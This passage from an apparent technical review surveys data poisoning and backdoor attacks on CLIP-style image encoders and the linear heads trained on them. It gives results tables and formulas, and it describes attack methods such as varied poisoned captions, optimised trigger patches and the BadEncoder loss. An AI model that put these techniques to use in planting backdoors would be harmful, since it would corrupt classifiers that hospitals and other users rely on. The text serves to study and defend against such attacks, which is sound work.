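Lu and colleagues ran the same attacks on three encoders trained without captions. A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 itself with SimCLR, a method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, were trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3. They also used the ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and PatchCamelyon, which consists of images of lymph-node tissue with or without cancer. The table shows how many percentage points clean accuracy fell at a poisoning rate of 3%.

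| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy | Any pixel values | Close to photographs | Feature matching | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 29.54 | 2.50 | 6.30 | 36.61 |
| MoCo ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 | 43.02 |
| MoCo vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 | 46.51 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 | 42.99 |
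| MoCo ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 | 37.99 |
| MoCo ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 | 50.00 |

The feature-matching results exclude outliers, except in the SimCLR row, where the poisoned images were already within the normal range.

Training the encoder on captions seems to make little difference to how vulnerable the head is to poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the results for CLIP and the MoCo ResNet-50 are within two points of each other for every attack. The vision transformer has by far the highest clean accuracy, but feature matching reduces its accuracy by only 0.88 points less than it reduces the ResNet-50's. This is rather weak evidence that a better encoder protects against poisoned labelled data. In relative terms the transformer does worse, because its error rate rises nearly sevenfold, from 1.10% to 7.43%.

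Adding more poison lowers accuracy further, but with sharply diminishing returns. On the vision transformer, feature matching without outliers lowered accuracy by 6.33 points at a poisoning rate of 3%, 7.89 at 10%, 15.04 at 50% and 19.27 at 100%. Increasing the number of poisoned images 33-fold, from 3% to 100%, therefore only tripled the drop in accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also tried to solve the nested problem directly by following its gradient while the head trained. On the MoCo ResNet-50, with a 3% poisoning rate and no limits on the pixels, this lowered accuracy by 5.19 points, compared with 39.35 for gradient cancelling. With the usual pixel limits, the direct method lowered accuracy by 3.32 points and gradient cancelling by 4.40, so the choice of target head mattered much less when the poisoned images had to look normal.

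Freezing the encoder may itself help the victim. In Lu, Kamath and Yu's 2023 experiments on networks trained end to end, restricting the poisoned data reduced the damage by about 10 points at a 3% poisoning rate. On the frozen SimCLR encoder, the restrictions reduced the damage by 27 points, from 29.54 to 2.50.

### Whether a change of domain makes the head more fragile

Lu and colleagues conclude that a head is easier to poison when its task differs from the encoder's training data. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of that difference.

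They compare the SimCLR encoder, which learned from CIFAR-10, with the MoCo ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 did more damage with the ImageNet encoder. But that encoder is also a larger network, was trained with a different method, and gives the head 2,048 features instead of 512. They also enlarged its input images from 32 to 224 pixels across. For the feature matching attack, most of the difference between the encoders came from outliers. Accuracy fell by 6.30 points with the SimCLR encoder, whether or not outliers were removed. With the ImageNet encoder, it fell by 21.53 points before removal and 7.21 after.

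The results on PatchCamelyon are stronger evidence. PatchCamelyon's tissue slides look much less like ImageNet's photographs than CIFAR-10's images do, and feature matching did about twice as much damage as on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy from 79.12% to 63.79%. With no limit on pixel changes, accuracy dropped to 30.07%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because a two-class head can learn to give the opposite answer.

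However, Lu and colleagues trained the PatchCamelyon head on 5,000 clean images instead of 50,000, and two classes instead of ten. Fewer examples constrain a head with thousands of weights less tightly, so 150 poisoned images may be enough to distort it. Without a CIFAR-10 head trained on 5,000 images of two classes, nobody can tell how much of the extra damage comes from the change of domain.

Weak separation between the classes is another possible cause, since Suya and colleagues linked separation to resistance. A clean accuracy of 79% with only two classes suggests that healthy and cancerous tissue overlap considerably in the encoder's features. Both explanations could be right, since an unfamiliar subject may cause the overlap. But unfamiliarity doesn't always make a head fragile. In the truck-and-ship experiment, networks that had never seen either class gave much the same results as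 networks that had.

CIFAR-100 has almost the same clean accuracy as PatchCamelyon, and its images also come from outside ImageNet, yet most attacks did less damage on it than on CIFAR-10. Low clean accuracy by itself is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage an attack will do. The PatchCamelyon result matters for hospitals whatever its cause, because it is common in medicine to have only a few thousand slides and a yes-or-no question.

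### How far the CLIP result extends

The CLIP test covers one encoder at one poisoning rate on one easy task. Lu and colleagues used the same random seed for every attack, which makes the comparisons fairer but does not show how much the results vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. It is also unclear from their experiments whether newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 behave in the same way.

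The results also depend on the attacker having the victim's own images and being able to calculate their average gradient. An attacker with similar images might estimate that average fairly well, since no single image affects it much, but the experiments don't test this. Gupta and colleagues assume far less in their work on changed labels, where the attacker knows only the type of classifier and not how the victim trains it.

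### Targeted poisoning of a head

An attacker who wants to change how the head classifies one image has an easier job. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker added faint noise to 25 of these images, or 1%, and left their labels and the size of the training set unchanged.

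The experiments compared two attacks. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image, such as one of a frog, until its features lie close to those of the target, such as a particular photograph of a plane. The head learns to label that region of feature space "frog", and the plane falls inside it. Bullseye polytope uses several altered images whose features surround the target's, with the target near the middle.

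Xu and colleagues tested whether some target images are easier to attack than others. They trained models on clean data from 100 random starting points and measured how confidently the models assigned each test image its correct label during training. They then attacked the 50 images in each class with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest, choosing only from images that every clean model labelled correctly at the end of training.

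| Attack | Success on confident images | Success on uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

An average over random targets would hide these differences between images. A marketplace might find that a few altered training images are enough to make its classifier mislabel an unusual product photo but not an ordinary one, even though the classifier labels both correctly when trained on clean data.

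The bullseye polytope attack succeeded on about half of the confident images with 25 poisoned examples, whereas Lu and colleagues needed 1,500 to lower clean accuracy by a few points. The two experiments use different encoders and training sets, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A targeted attacker has to imitate the features of an actual photograph, so at least one normal-looking image with those features must exist, but the features that ruin a whole head may not belong to any photograph.

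Xu and colleagues also propose a way to find vulnerable images without running an attack. Starting from the clean model, they calculate the smallest single training step that would give an image the attacker's label. Images that need a smaller step should be easier to poison. Calculating this for all nine wrong labels takes about 1.3 seconds per image, which would be practical for a list of especially important images. The measure was generally reliable on networks trained from scratch, and would be worth testing on CLIP probes, where only the head changes.

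### Backdoors on frozen encoders

Recent backdoor attacks on frozen CLIP models mostly use prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and learns a few vectors that are fed into the text encoder alongside each class name. In *BadCLIP* (2023), a small network generates these vectors for each image. The attacker trains the network so that a faint noise pattern in the image changes the class descriptions in favour of the attacker's label.

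In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested this attack and three others on a frozen CLIP vision transformer, using ten datasets. They poisoned 10% of the tuning images for the three attacks they adapted from ordinary image classifiers. On classes seen in training, the average attack success rate ranged from 78.84% on ImageNet to 97.82% on a set of flower photographs. The ImageNet average has a standard deviation of 39 points, so at least one attack must have done much worse than the others. Their averages for clean accuracy include unpoisoned models, so they don't isolate the effect of the backdoors.

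These success rates don't carry over to linear probes. Jindal and colleagues found that in the prompt-tuning attack, the image features of triggered and clean pictures largely overlapped, while the vectors sent to the text encoder collapsed into a tight cluster. The backdoor was almost entirely on the text side, so a linear head would barely distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones. The attacker is also the company that trains the model for the customer, so it controls much more than the labelled images.

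Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied similar attacks in *BAPLe++*, using four CLIP-style medical models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The attacker trains a prompt and an almost invisible trigger together, then gives the prompt to a hospital or posts it online. Some of these backdoors still worked when Khan and colleagues moved the prompt and trigger to a different medical model, though this depended on the dataset and the direction of the move. This route wouldn't affect a hospital that trained its own linear head, because the hospital wouldn't use the prompt.

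A backdoor placed only in a head's training images also needs a trigger that already changes the frozen encoder's features, because training the head can't make the encoder more sensitive to it. For a simplified model that learns no features of its own, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives the same product as Granziol and Flynn's formula, the poisoned share times the square of the trigger's strength. The strength is squared because it affects both how far poisoning tilts the classifier and how far the trigger then moves a test image. A trigger half as strong therefore needs four times as many poisoned images.

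An arbitrary trigger pattern may barely change the features. In the same model, a frozen feature that points in a random direction captures on average only 1/*d* of the trigger's squared strength, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. This estimate is less reliable for a skilled attacker, because CLIP's features are far from random and an attacker who knows the encoder could choose a pattern that affects them strongly.

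In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used visible content as the trigger instead of an added pattern. They took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that scored highest for a concept such as "engine" or "mirror" and gave them the attacker's label. They then trained part of a CLIP vision transformer together with its head. The attack success rate was 100% for all ten concepts in their main test, while clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 96.4% and 97.8%. Success stayed near 100% when they trained more than six of the encoder's last layers, but dropped when they trained fewer. A linear probe trains none of the encoder's layers, so it should be harder to backdoor in this way, even though CLIP's features already contain some information about the concept.

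## Experiments that poison the captioned images used for pre-training

A handful of poisoned captions may be enough to change the features an encoder produces, which an attacker who poisons only a head's training images cannot do. Carlini and Terzis added three false image-caption pairs to a training set of three million, and the resulting CLIP models gave a chosen image the attacker's label 40% of the time. Whenever their targeted attacks succeeded against zero-shot classification, they also succeeded against a linear probe, but their backdoors could succeed against zero-shot classification without affecting the probe.

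### The first experiments

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch, each with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on two sets of captioned web images. Conceptual Captions has 3 million pairs, and the other set was a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. Training a model took about 100 GPU-hours on the smaller set and 600 on the larger. They tested each model as a zero-shot classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and also trained a linear probe on 50,000 random ImageNet images, about 50 per class.

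Each targeted poisoning attack used a random image and a random ImageNet class, and added between 1 and 512 pairs of that image with captions about that class. Several attacks could share one model because each concerns a single image, so 32 models were enough. The backdoor attacks put a checkerboard patch in the top left corner of many different images and gave these images captions about the attacker's class. A model could hold only one backdoor, so each poisoning rate needed its own 32 models, and testing three rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

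| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate (captioned set) | Zero-shot attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Conceptual Captions | 3 of 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted, YFCC | 15 of 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor, Conceptual Captions | 300 of 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |

No poisoned model had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images. Carlini and Terzis don't report clean accuracy for the probes. An earlier targeted attack on classifiers that learn mostly from unlabelled images needed a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a thousand times higher than theirs.

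These success rates are rough. With 32 models, 40% means about 13 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 58%. Carlini and Terzis say that the YFCC models were not much harder to poison, but the attack there used five times as many pairs and succeeded half as often, though chance could account for the lower success rate. The paper's text also mistakenly gives the lowest backdoor poisoning rate as 0.0005%, but the plotted results start at 150 pairs in 3 million, which is 0.005%.

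### Why the captions have to vary

Carlini and Terzis paired each target image with many different captions so that training would change the image encoder, which a probe depends on, and not just the text encoder.

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a dog to be labelled "basketball". If the attacker repeats one odd sentence about a basketball, training can move that sentence's text embedding towards the dog's image embedding. With thirty different captions, it would have to move all thirty text embeddings. Many of those captions contain words that also appear in honest captions of basketball photographs, so moving them would raise the loss on those honest pairs, while moving the embedding of the one dog photograph would affect other pairs much less.

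Variety also affects where the image goes. As an illustration, split each caption's vector into a part of length 0.6 that all basketball captions share and a part of length 0.8 that belongs to that caption alone. The poison pulls the image towards the average of its captions. If the individual parts are at right angles to one another, they partly cancel in the average, and the cosine between the average of *m* captions and the shared direction is

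$$
\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36+0.64/m}}
$$

This rises from 0.60 with one caption to 0.79 with three, 0.92 with ten and 0.97 with thirty. With more captions, the dog image ends up near basketballs in general instead of near a single caption. Real basketball photographs are in the same part of the space because training has pulled them towards similar captions, so a head trained without the attacker's captions is still likely to label the dog "basketball".

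Carlini and Terzis argue for varied captions but do not compare them with repeated ones. Later experiments support parts of their argument. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), Yang, He and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP model on data in which some captions about sheep came with photographs of aeroplanes. They repeated this with one or both encoders frozen. The table shows how often a search with a new caption about sheep returned an aeroplane among its first five results.

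| Encoders free to change | Searches with an aeroplane in the first five |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8% |
| Text only | 79.2% |
| Image only | 85.6% |
| Both | 86.4% |

Poisoning can work almost entirely through either encoder, so an attack on image search can work well without changing the image encoder. When both encoders could change, poisoning shifted the image features further from those of an unpoisoned model than it shifted the text features. This suggests that much of the change happens in the image encoder in practice, although the size of the shift is only a rough guide to how much each encoder contributes to the attack.

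*ToxicTextCLIP* has the most direct evidence on caption variety. Its attack generates captions for 24 target images, each with its own false label. Ordinary caption generation produced repetitive text, and the attack succeeded on 18 of the 24 images. Favouring different wordings and dropping near-duplicates raised the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.56 to 0.97 and the number of successes to 23. The gain is only five images, and the test used zero-shot classification, so it doesn't show which encoder changed.

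### What happened to the probes

In targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis's linear probe was vulnerable if and only if the zero-shot classifier was. Training the probe on ordinary, correctly labeled ImageNet photographs did not protect it. The match also suggests that varying the captions worked as intended and the poison affected the image encoder.

The backdoors did not follow this pattern, since a model could be vulnerable in zero-shot use even when a probe on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis could not explain this and left it to future work. The result may not generalize. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) rebuilt the attack on another encoder and found that a classifier on its frozen features was fully compromised.

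Summaries of the 2021 paper sometimes omit this finding. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) says that the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time and that linear probes inherit the backdoor. The 2021 paper reports a 50% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and says that a probe can escape the backdoor.

### A similarity score for triggered images

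Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for a broad comparison, so Carlini and Terzis devised a measure that varies less from model to model. They call it the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar unrelated images are to each other with and without the trigger. Write *f*(*u*) for the vector of image *u*, scaled to length one, and *u* ⊕ *t* for the same image with the trigger added. The printed definition amounts to

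$$
\frac{\operatorname{Mean}\,\langle f(u\oplus t),\,f(v\oplus t)\rangle-\operatorname{Mean}\,\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}\,\langle f(u),\,f(v)\rangle}
$$

where the means and the variance are over pairs of images *u* and *v*. In a model with 0.01% poison, two ordinary images had a typical similarity of 0.1, and two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78.

The printed z-score formula divides by the variance, which is probably a misprint for the standard deviation. Carlini and Terzis describe the rise from 0.1 to 0.78 as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance is about 0.018. Dividing the rise of 0.68 by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they report for successful backdoors are mostly between 2 and 6. Dividing by the standard deviation would give a maximum possible score of about 6.6 in this model,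 for identical vectors.

The score is useful because images with similar features tend to get the same label. For natural ImageNet photographs, the chance that two images share a label rises roughly exponentially with their similarity. Carlini and Terzis therefore treat the score as a direct measure of attack success, which slightly overstates what it shows. A high score means that triggered images have similar features, but a given classifier may not label them with the attacker's class. If a probe put them all in some other class, the attack success rate would be zero.

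### Dataset size, model size and the patch

The remaining tests in the 2021 paper use this score, with eight models per setting, and show how easily a backdoor forms in the image encoder. None of them includes linear probe results.

The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score was nearly the same for training sets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score was stable for training sets of up to a million pairs, then dropped at two and three million. Adding clean data therefore weakens the attack, but slowly. OpenAI's training set was over a hundred times larger than the largest one in this test, so 300 pairs may not be enough there. The lower success of targeted poisoning on YFCC is another reason for caution.

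Larger models were easier to backdoor. An encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, scores varied greatly, with 5.4 in one model and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, every score was between 5.1 and 5.9. A small encoder may lack the capacity to learn the patch in addition to everything else. Even the largest encoder in this test is small by today's standards, and its scores were already close to the maximum.

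The backdoor can work with a very small patch. On images 224 pixels across, a 2 × 2 pixel patch failed, but the backdoor began to work at 4 × 4, which covers 0.03% of the image. The standard 16 × 16 patch, which covers 0.5%, did significantly better. A 32 × 32 patch brought no clear improvement and may have been slightly worse. Smaller patches might work with more than the 75 poisoned pairs used in this test.

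Whether the patch works better in a fixed or a random position depends on the amount of poison. Carlini and Terzis compared patches that were always in the top left corner with patches in random places, at five poisoning rates from 0.0025% to 0.05%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the fixed position gave a score of 2.5, as long as the test images had the patch in the same corner. Random positions gave a score near zero, because the model saw too few examples to learn that the patch mattered wherever it was. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked better. More poison strengthened the fixed-position backdoor only slightly, but it made the random-position one much stronger and effective wherever the patch appeared in a test image. This makes random placement more useful to an attacker who can't control how images are cropped.

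### Later attacks

Later work has made attacks stronger, but much of it doesn't test linear probes. The two main attacks with probe results come from overlapping teams: *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and its follow-up, *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 *BadCLIP* works differently from the 2023 attack of the same name, which targets learned prompts.

| Attack | How the poisoned model was trained | Linear probe tested | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
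|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, He and colleagues | Fine-tuned from CLIP | No | Not measured | Image search only |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | From scratch | No | 32.23% (zero-shot) | 95.83% (zero-shot) |
| *BadCLIP* (2024) | Fine-tuned from CLIP | Yes, ImageNet | 64.38% | 99.14% |
| *BadCLIP++* | Fine-tuned from CLIP | Yes, ImageNet | 64.44% | 87.43% |

Yang, He and colleagues extended poisoning from single images to whole classes. In the sheep example, the test captions and aeroplane photographs were new to the model, so it had learned a general link between sheep and aeroplanes. This took 125 false pairs, or 0.08% of the fine-tuning set. Image search otherwise worked almost as well as it did without poison. The correct image was among the first ten results for 96.8% of captions, compared with 97.1% for the unpoisoned model. The team also tried all pairs of 20 classes, and most of the attacks worked.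 Linking a class to "person" was harder, probably because people appear in many photographs labelled as something else.

*ToxicTextCLIP* improved the false captions. Captions taken from real photographs of the target class often also describe the surroundings, which can move the image's embedding away from that class. The attack favours captions whose background suits the class, such as a kitchen for a refrigerator, and generates more like them. It paired each of 24 target images with 35 captions, making 840 false pairs in a training set of one million. A simpler attack that reused existing captions succeeded on 15 of the 24 images.

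On YFCC, the attack lowered clean accuracy from 11.01% to 9.02%. This drop is almost a fifth of the original accuracy and larger than the drop on Conceptual Captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* also describes backdoors whose trigger is a word or sentence in a search query. These can't be triggered through a linear probe because it has no text input.

### A patch that already resembles the target

*BadCLIP* starts from the encoder OpenAI released. Liang, Zhu and colleagues first kept that encoder frozen and adjusted a trigger patch so that any image carrying the patch would have features close to those of banana captions and real photographs of bananas. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500, or 0.3%, carried the patch and a caption about bananas. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning with several older triggers. They trained the probes on 50,000 clean ImageNet images, the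 same number Carlini and Terzis used.

| Trigger | Zero-shot clean accuracy | Zero-shot attack success | Probe clean accuracy | Probe attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 58.69% | 96.34% | 64.59% | 0.18% |
| Blended (faint overlaid picture) | 59.56% | 97.69% | 64.38% | 0.05% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 58.87% | 80.38% | 64.55% | 0.01% |
| SSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 58.48% | 50.28% | 64.53% | 0.02% |
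| TrojanVQA (patch designed for question answering) | 58.60% | 98.21% | 64.56% | 0.01% |
| *BadCLIP* | 58.60% | 98.81% | 64.38% | 99.14% |

The first five rows confirm the 2021 finding, with much larger differences. The success rate of BadNets, the attack closest to that of Carlini and Terzis, fell from 96.34% in zero-shot use to 0.18% with a probe, near the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The adjusted patch kept its full effect, so training a new head on clean labels is not a general defence against a backdoor in the encoder. Clean accuracy does not reveal the difference, since all six probes are within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

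It is unclear how much of this success comes from poisoning, because the comparison gives no attack success rate for the unpoisoned model. The patch was designed to look like a banana to the original encoder, so it might fool a probe on that encoder without any poisoned training. The attacker also has to know the starting encoder, and adds the poison in a short final round of training instead of mixing it into the 400 million original pairs. The result therefore applies best to someone who downloads a modified encoder or fine-tunes a public one on poisoned data.

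### The 2026 version

*BadCLIP++* uses a pattern like a QR code as its trigger, which looks natural on a poster or package, and inserts the attacker's phrase into the image's true caption instead of replacing it. Liang, Jing and colleagues adjust the pattern so that all triggered images form a tight cluster near the target class. In the full version of the attack, they also add terms to the training loss that keep the backdoor in place, so the attacker must control the training as well as the data.

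With the same 1,500 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time in zero-shot use and 87.43% of the time on the linear probe. The probe's clean accuracy was 64.44%, against 65.21% for an unpoisoned model. On a probe trained for a different task, CIFAR-10, with "dog" as the target, clean accuracy was 87.57% and attack success was 47.80%, less than half the zero-shot rate.

Liang, Jing and colleagues also retested *BadCLIP* and got a probe attack success rate of 76.00% on ImageNet, 23 points below the original figure, although its zero-shot rate was the same 98.81%. On CIFAR-10 the probe attack succeeded 8.06% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Details such as how the probe was trained may matter a good deal, so a single reported success rate for a probe attack is less reliable than two decimal places suggest.

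Some of the other probe results are hard to interpret. For a set of pet photographs, *BadCLIP++* reports a success rate of 72.91%, counting any label related to the target as a success. But all twelve comparison attacks scored between 55% and 72% on this measure, including one that had almost no effect in zero-shot use. If any dog breed counts as a success, an accurate, unpoisoned classifier would score about two-thirds, because 25 of the 37 breeds in the set are dogs.

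In a more informative test, Liang, Jing and colleagues made the poisoned data with CLIP's ResNet-50 and used it to train other architectures, without the extra loss terms. On CLIP's vision transformer, the new attack succeeded 98.74% of the time with a linear probe, and clean accuracy was 65.15%, against 66.91% without poison. The older triggers again succeeded at most 0.10% of the time. But they succeeded between 15% and 57% of the time on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, which also learn from images and text but connect them differently. Probes may therefore resist simple patches because of CLIP's two separate encoders, or because of how these particular models were fine-tuned, and this resistance may not extend to other image-text models.

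## Reuse tests: whether a backdoor survives a newly trained head

Training a new head on clean labels disables some encoder backdoors and barely affects others. In three published tests that used a simple patch as the trigger, attack success through the new head was 0.19%, 89.81% and 100%. All three backdoors worked at least 97% of the time in zero-shot use. The outcome seems to depend on where the encoder places triggered images relative to real photographs of the attacker's class.

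### How a new head could miss a backdoor

The following example uses invented features to show a possible mechanism. An encoder gives every image three features. Clean dog photographs lie at (1, 0, 0) and clean cat photographs at (0, 1, 0). The text features are (1, 0, 0) for "a photo of a dog" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "a photo of a cat". Zero-shot classification gets the clean images right, since a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the cat caption and 0 to the dog caption.

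The third feature is zero in every clean image, so a head trained on these images with the usual penalty on large weights gives it zero weight and classifies by comparing the first two. Suppose the attacker wants triggered dogs to be labeled "cat". Two poisoned encoders might put a triggered dog at different points in feature space.

| Features of the triggered dog | Similarity to dog caption | Similarity to cat caption | Zero-shot label | Label from the new head |
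|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.64 | Cat | Dog |
| (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0.58 | Cat | Cat |

Training on poisoned captions rewards moving the triggered dog's embedding towards the cat caption in any direction, including along the third feature, where there are no real cats. The first encoder moves the embedding only along that feature, which doesn't affect the predictions of a head trained on photographs. The second encoder puts the triggered dog almost on top of the real cats, so any head that recognises cats will mislabel it.

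### Placing triggered images next to a real one

An attacker who can edit the encoder can aim for the second outcome directly. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) did this in *BadEncoder* by turning a clean encoder *f* into a backdoored encoder *f*′. Their attacker controls the encoder's weights, which goes beyond data poisoning, but cannot access the new head's labelled images or training process.

The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and finds a reference image *r* of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. With *s* for cosine similarity and *x* for ordinary unlabelled images, the attack minimises

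$$
L=-\operatorname{Mean}\,s\big(f'(x\oplus t),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\,s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\lambda_2\operatorname{Mean}\,s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)
$$

The first term moves the embeddings of all triggered images towards the truck's embedding. The second keeps the truck's embedding where it was, so that a new head should still recognise the truck, and the third does the same for clean images in general.

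Jia and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's CLIP, using a white square covering 5% of the image as the trigger. They then trained new heads for three tasks. As a baseline, they also measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's label with the original encoder, which many later studies don't do.

| New task | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attacker's label, original encoder | Attack success rate |
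|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Objects (STL-10) | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| House numbers | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |

These heads had two hidden layers, so they weren't linear probes. A linear head would probably inherit the backdoor too, because the encoder gives triggered images almost the same features as real images of the target class.

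The attack's success also depends on how the new head classifies the reference image. Jia and colleagues attacked a smaller encoder, trained without captions, using three different photographs of trucks. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with the first truck, 11.64% with the second and 0.23% with the third. The head had misclassified the second and third trucks, so triggered images near them didn't get the label the attacker wanted. Using all three trucks together raised the success rate to 99.24%. One encoder could also carry separate triggers for three tasks, with success rates from 93.35% to 100%.

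### An audit of five attacks

In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues published an audit method called DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), which tests one poisoned model in several uses without training its encoders further. They reproduced five attacks on CLIP's ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, starting from OpenAI's weights. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, usually with "airplane" as the attacker's label.

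| Attack | Zero-shot | Classifier on frozen features | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| *BadCLIP* (2024, adjusted patch) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% |
| *BadCLIP* (2023, learned prompt) | 9.73% | 100.00% | 0.10% |

For the first three attacks, a new classifier gave no protection at all. The ten-class zero-shot rates near 10% are what guessing would produce.

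The retrieval results support the audit's main argument, that an attack's success in one use doesn't establish its success in another. They are hard to interpret, though, because an image trigger has an effect only if somebody puts it in an image, and Xiang and colleagues describe the retrieval measure for these attacks only loosely. Image backdoors can affect search in some settings. *BadCLIP++* reports that the 2024 *BadCLIP* attack still put the attacker's target first in 58.90% of triggered retrievals after the model had been fine-tuned on another set of captions.

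### Swapping the encoders

Xiang and colleagues combined clean and poisoned encoders from different copies of CLIP to find out which encoder carried each backdoor. The encoders can be swapped this way because they interact only through their features. If an attack works with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, it doesn't need the poisoned text encoder.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
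|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder* | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| *BadCLIP* (2024) | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |

They then calculated what share of the full effect each encoder produced alone. For the image encoder this is

$$
\frac{a_{\text{image}}-a_{\text{clean}}}{a_{\text{both}}-a_{\text{clean}}}
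$$

where *a* is the attack success rate. For the 2024 *BadCLIP*, the share is 90.01 out of 90.02 percentage points, or 99.99%. They attributed a backdoor to one encoder only if its share exceeded 70% and was at least 20 points above the next largest. The total effect also had to be at least five points, which *ToxicTextCLIP* didn't reach. Its 0.09% with both encoders poisoned equals its retrieval result, so its swaps probably used a retrieval test.

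A backdoor can reach a probe through the features only if the image encoder is poisoned, but the swap test can't show that a poisoned image encoder is sufficient. Only training a new head can show that. For the other three attacks, the results with both encoders poisoned match the zero-shot results, so those swaps evidently used text features as the classifier. In the dog-and-cat example, the first encoder would pass this test with any clean text encoder that produced the same caption features, yet the new head would still label the triggered image "dog".

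### The backdoor in a learned prompt

The 100% for the 2023 *BadCLIP* on frozen features is surprising, because that attack doesn't change the image encoder. It relies on a faint noise pattern and a learned prompt, and a linear probe doesn't use the prompt. With 16 training images per class, *BadCLIP*'s attack success rate across 11 datasets averaged 99.52% for classes in the training data and 99.02% for other classes. Clean accuracy on the training classes was 79.55%, compared with 80.47% for a similar prompt-learning method without a backdoor.

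Xiang and colleagues confirmed that the attack needs both the poisoned prompt and the trigger. Its success rate was 100% with both, 10.02% with the prompt alone and 9.98% with the trigger alone.

The 100% on frozen features probably also included the poisoned prompt, which would explain the conflict. The audit's appendix says this attack was originally tested on "downstream classification" with the prompt and trigger together, and it lists the same success rate and the same clean accuracy of 97.92%. If so, the figure isn't a result for a newly trained head. If a head trained on the untouched encoder did give every noisy image the attacker's label, the noise would be causing a clean model to misclassify images, and the encoder would contain no backdoor for the head to inherit.

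### A probe on a model poisoned from scratch

The clearest evidence that a simple patch can survive a linear probe comes from an appendix to *CleanCLIP*, a study of defences by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023). They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on three million captioned images, after adding a small patch of random noise to 1,500 of the images and replacing their captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". The model labelled 99.94% of images with the patch "banana" zero-shot, and its zero-shot accuracy on clean images was 19.06%.

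Bansal and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's features using clean ImageNet data. Clean accuracy doubled to about 40%, but 89.81% of triggered images still got the label "banana". The accuracy gain would give a user good reason to prefer the probe, but the backdoor would remain almost as effective. They report similar behaviour for their other attacks without giving the figures. Their repair method greatly reduced the backdoor's success through a probe.

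### Why the results disagree

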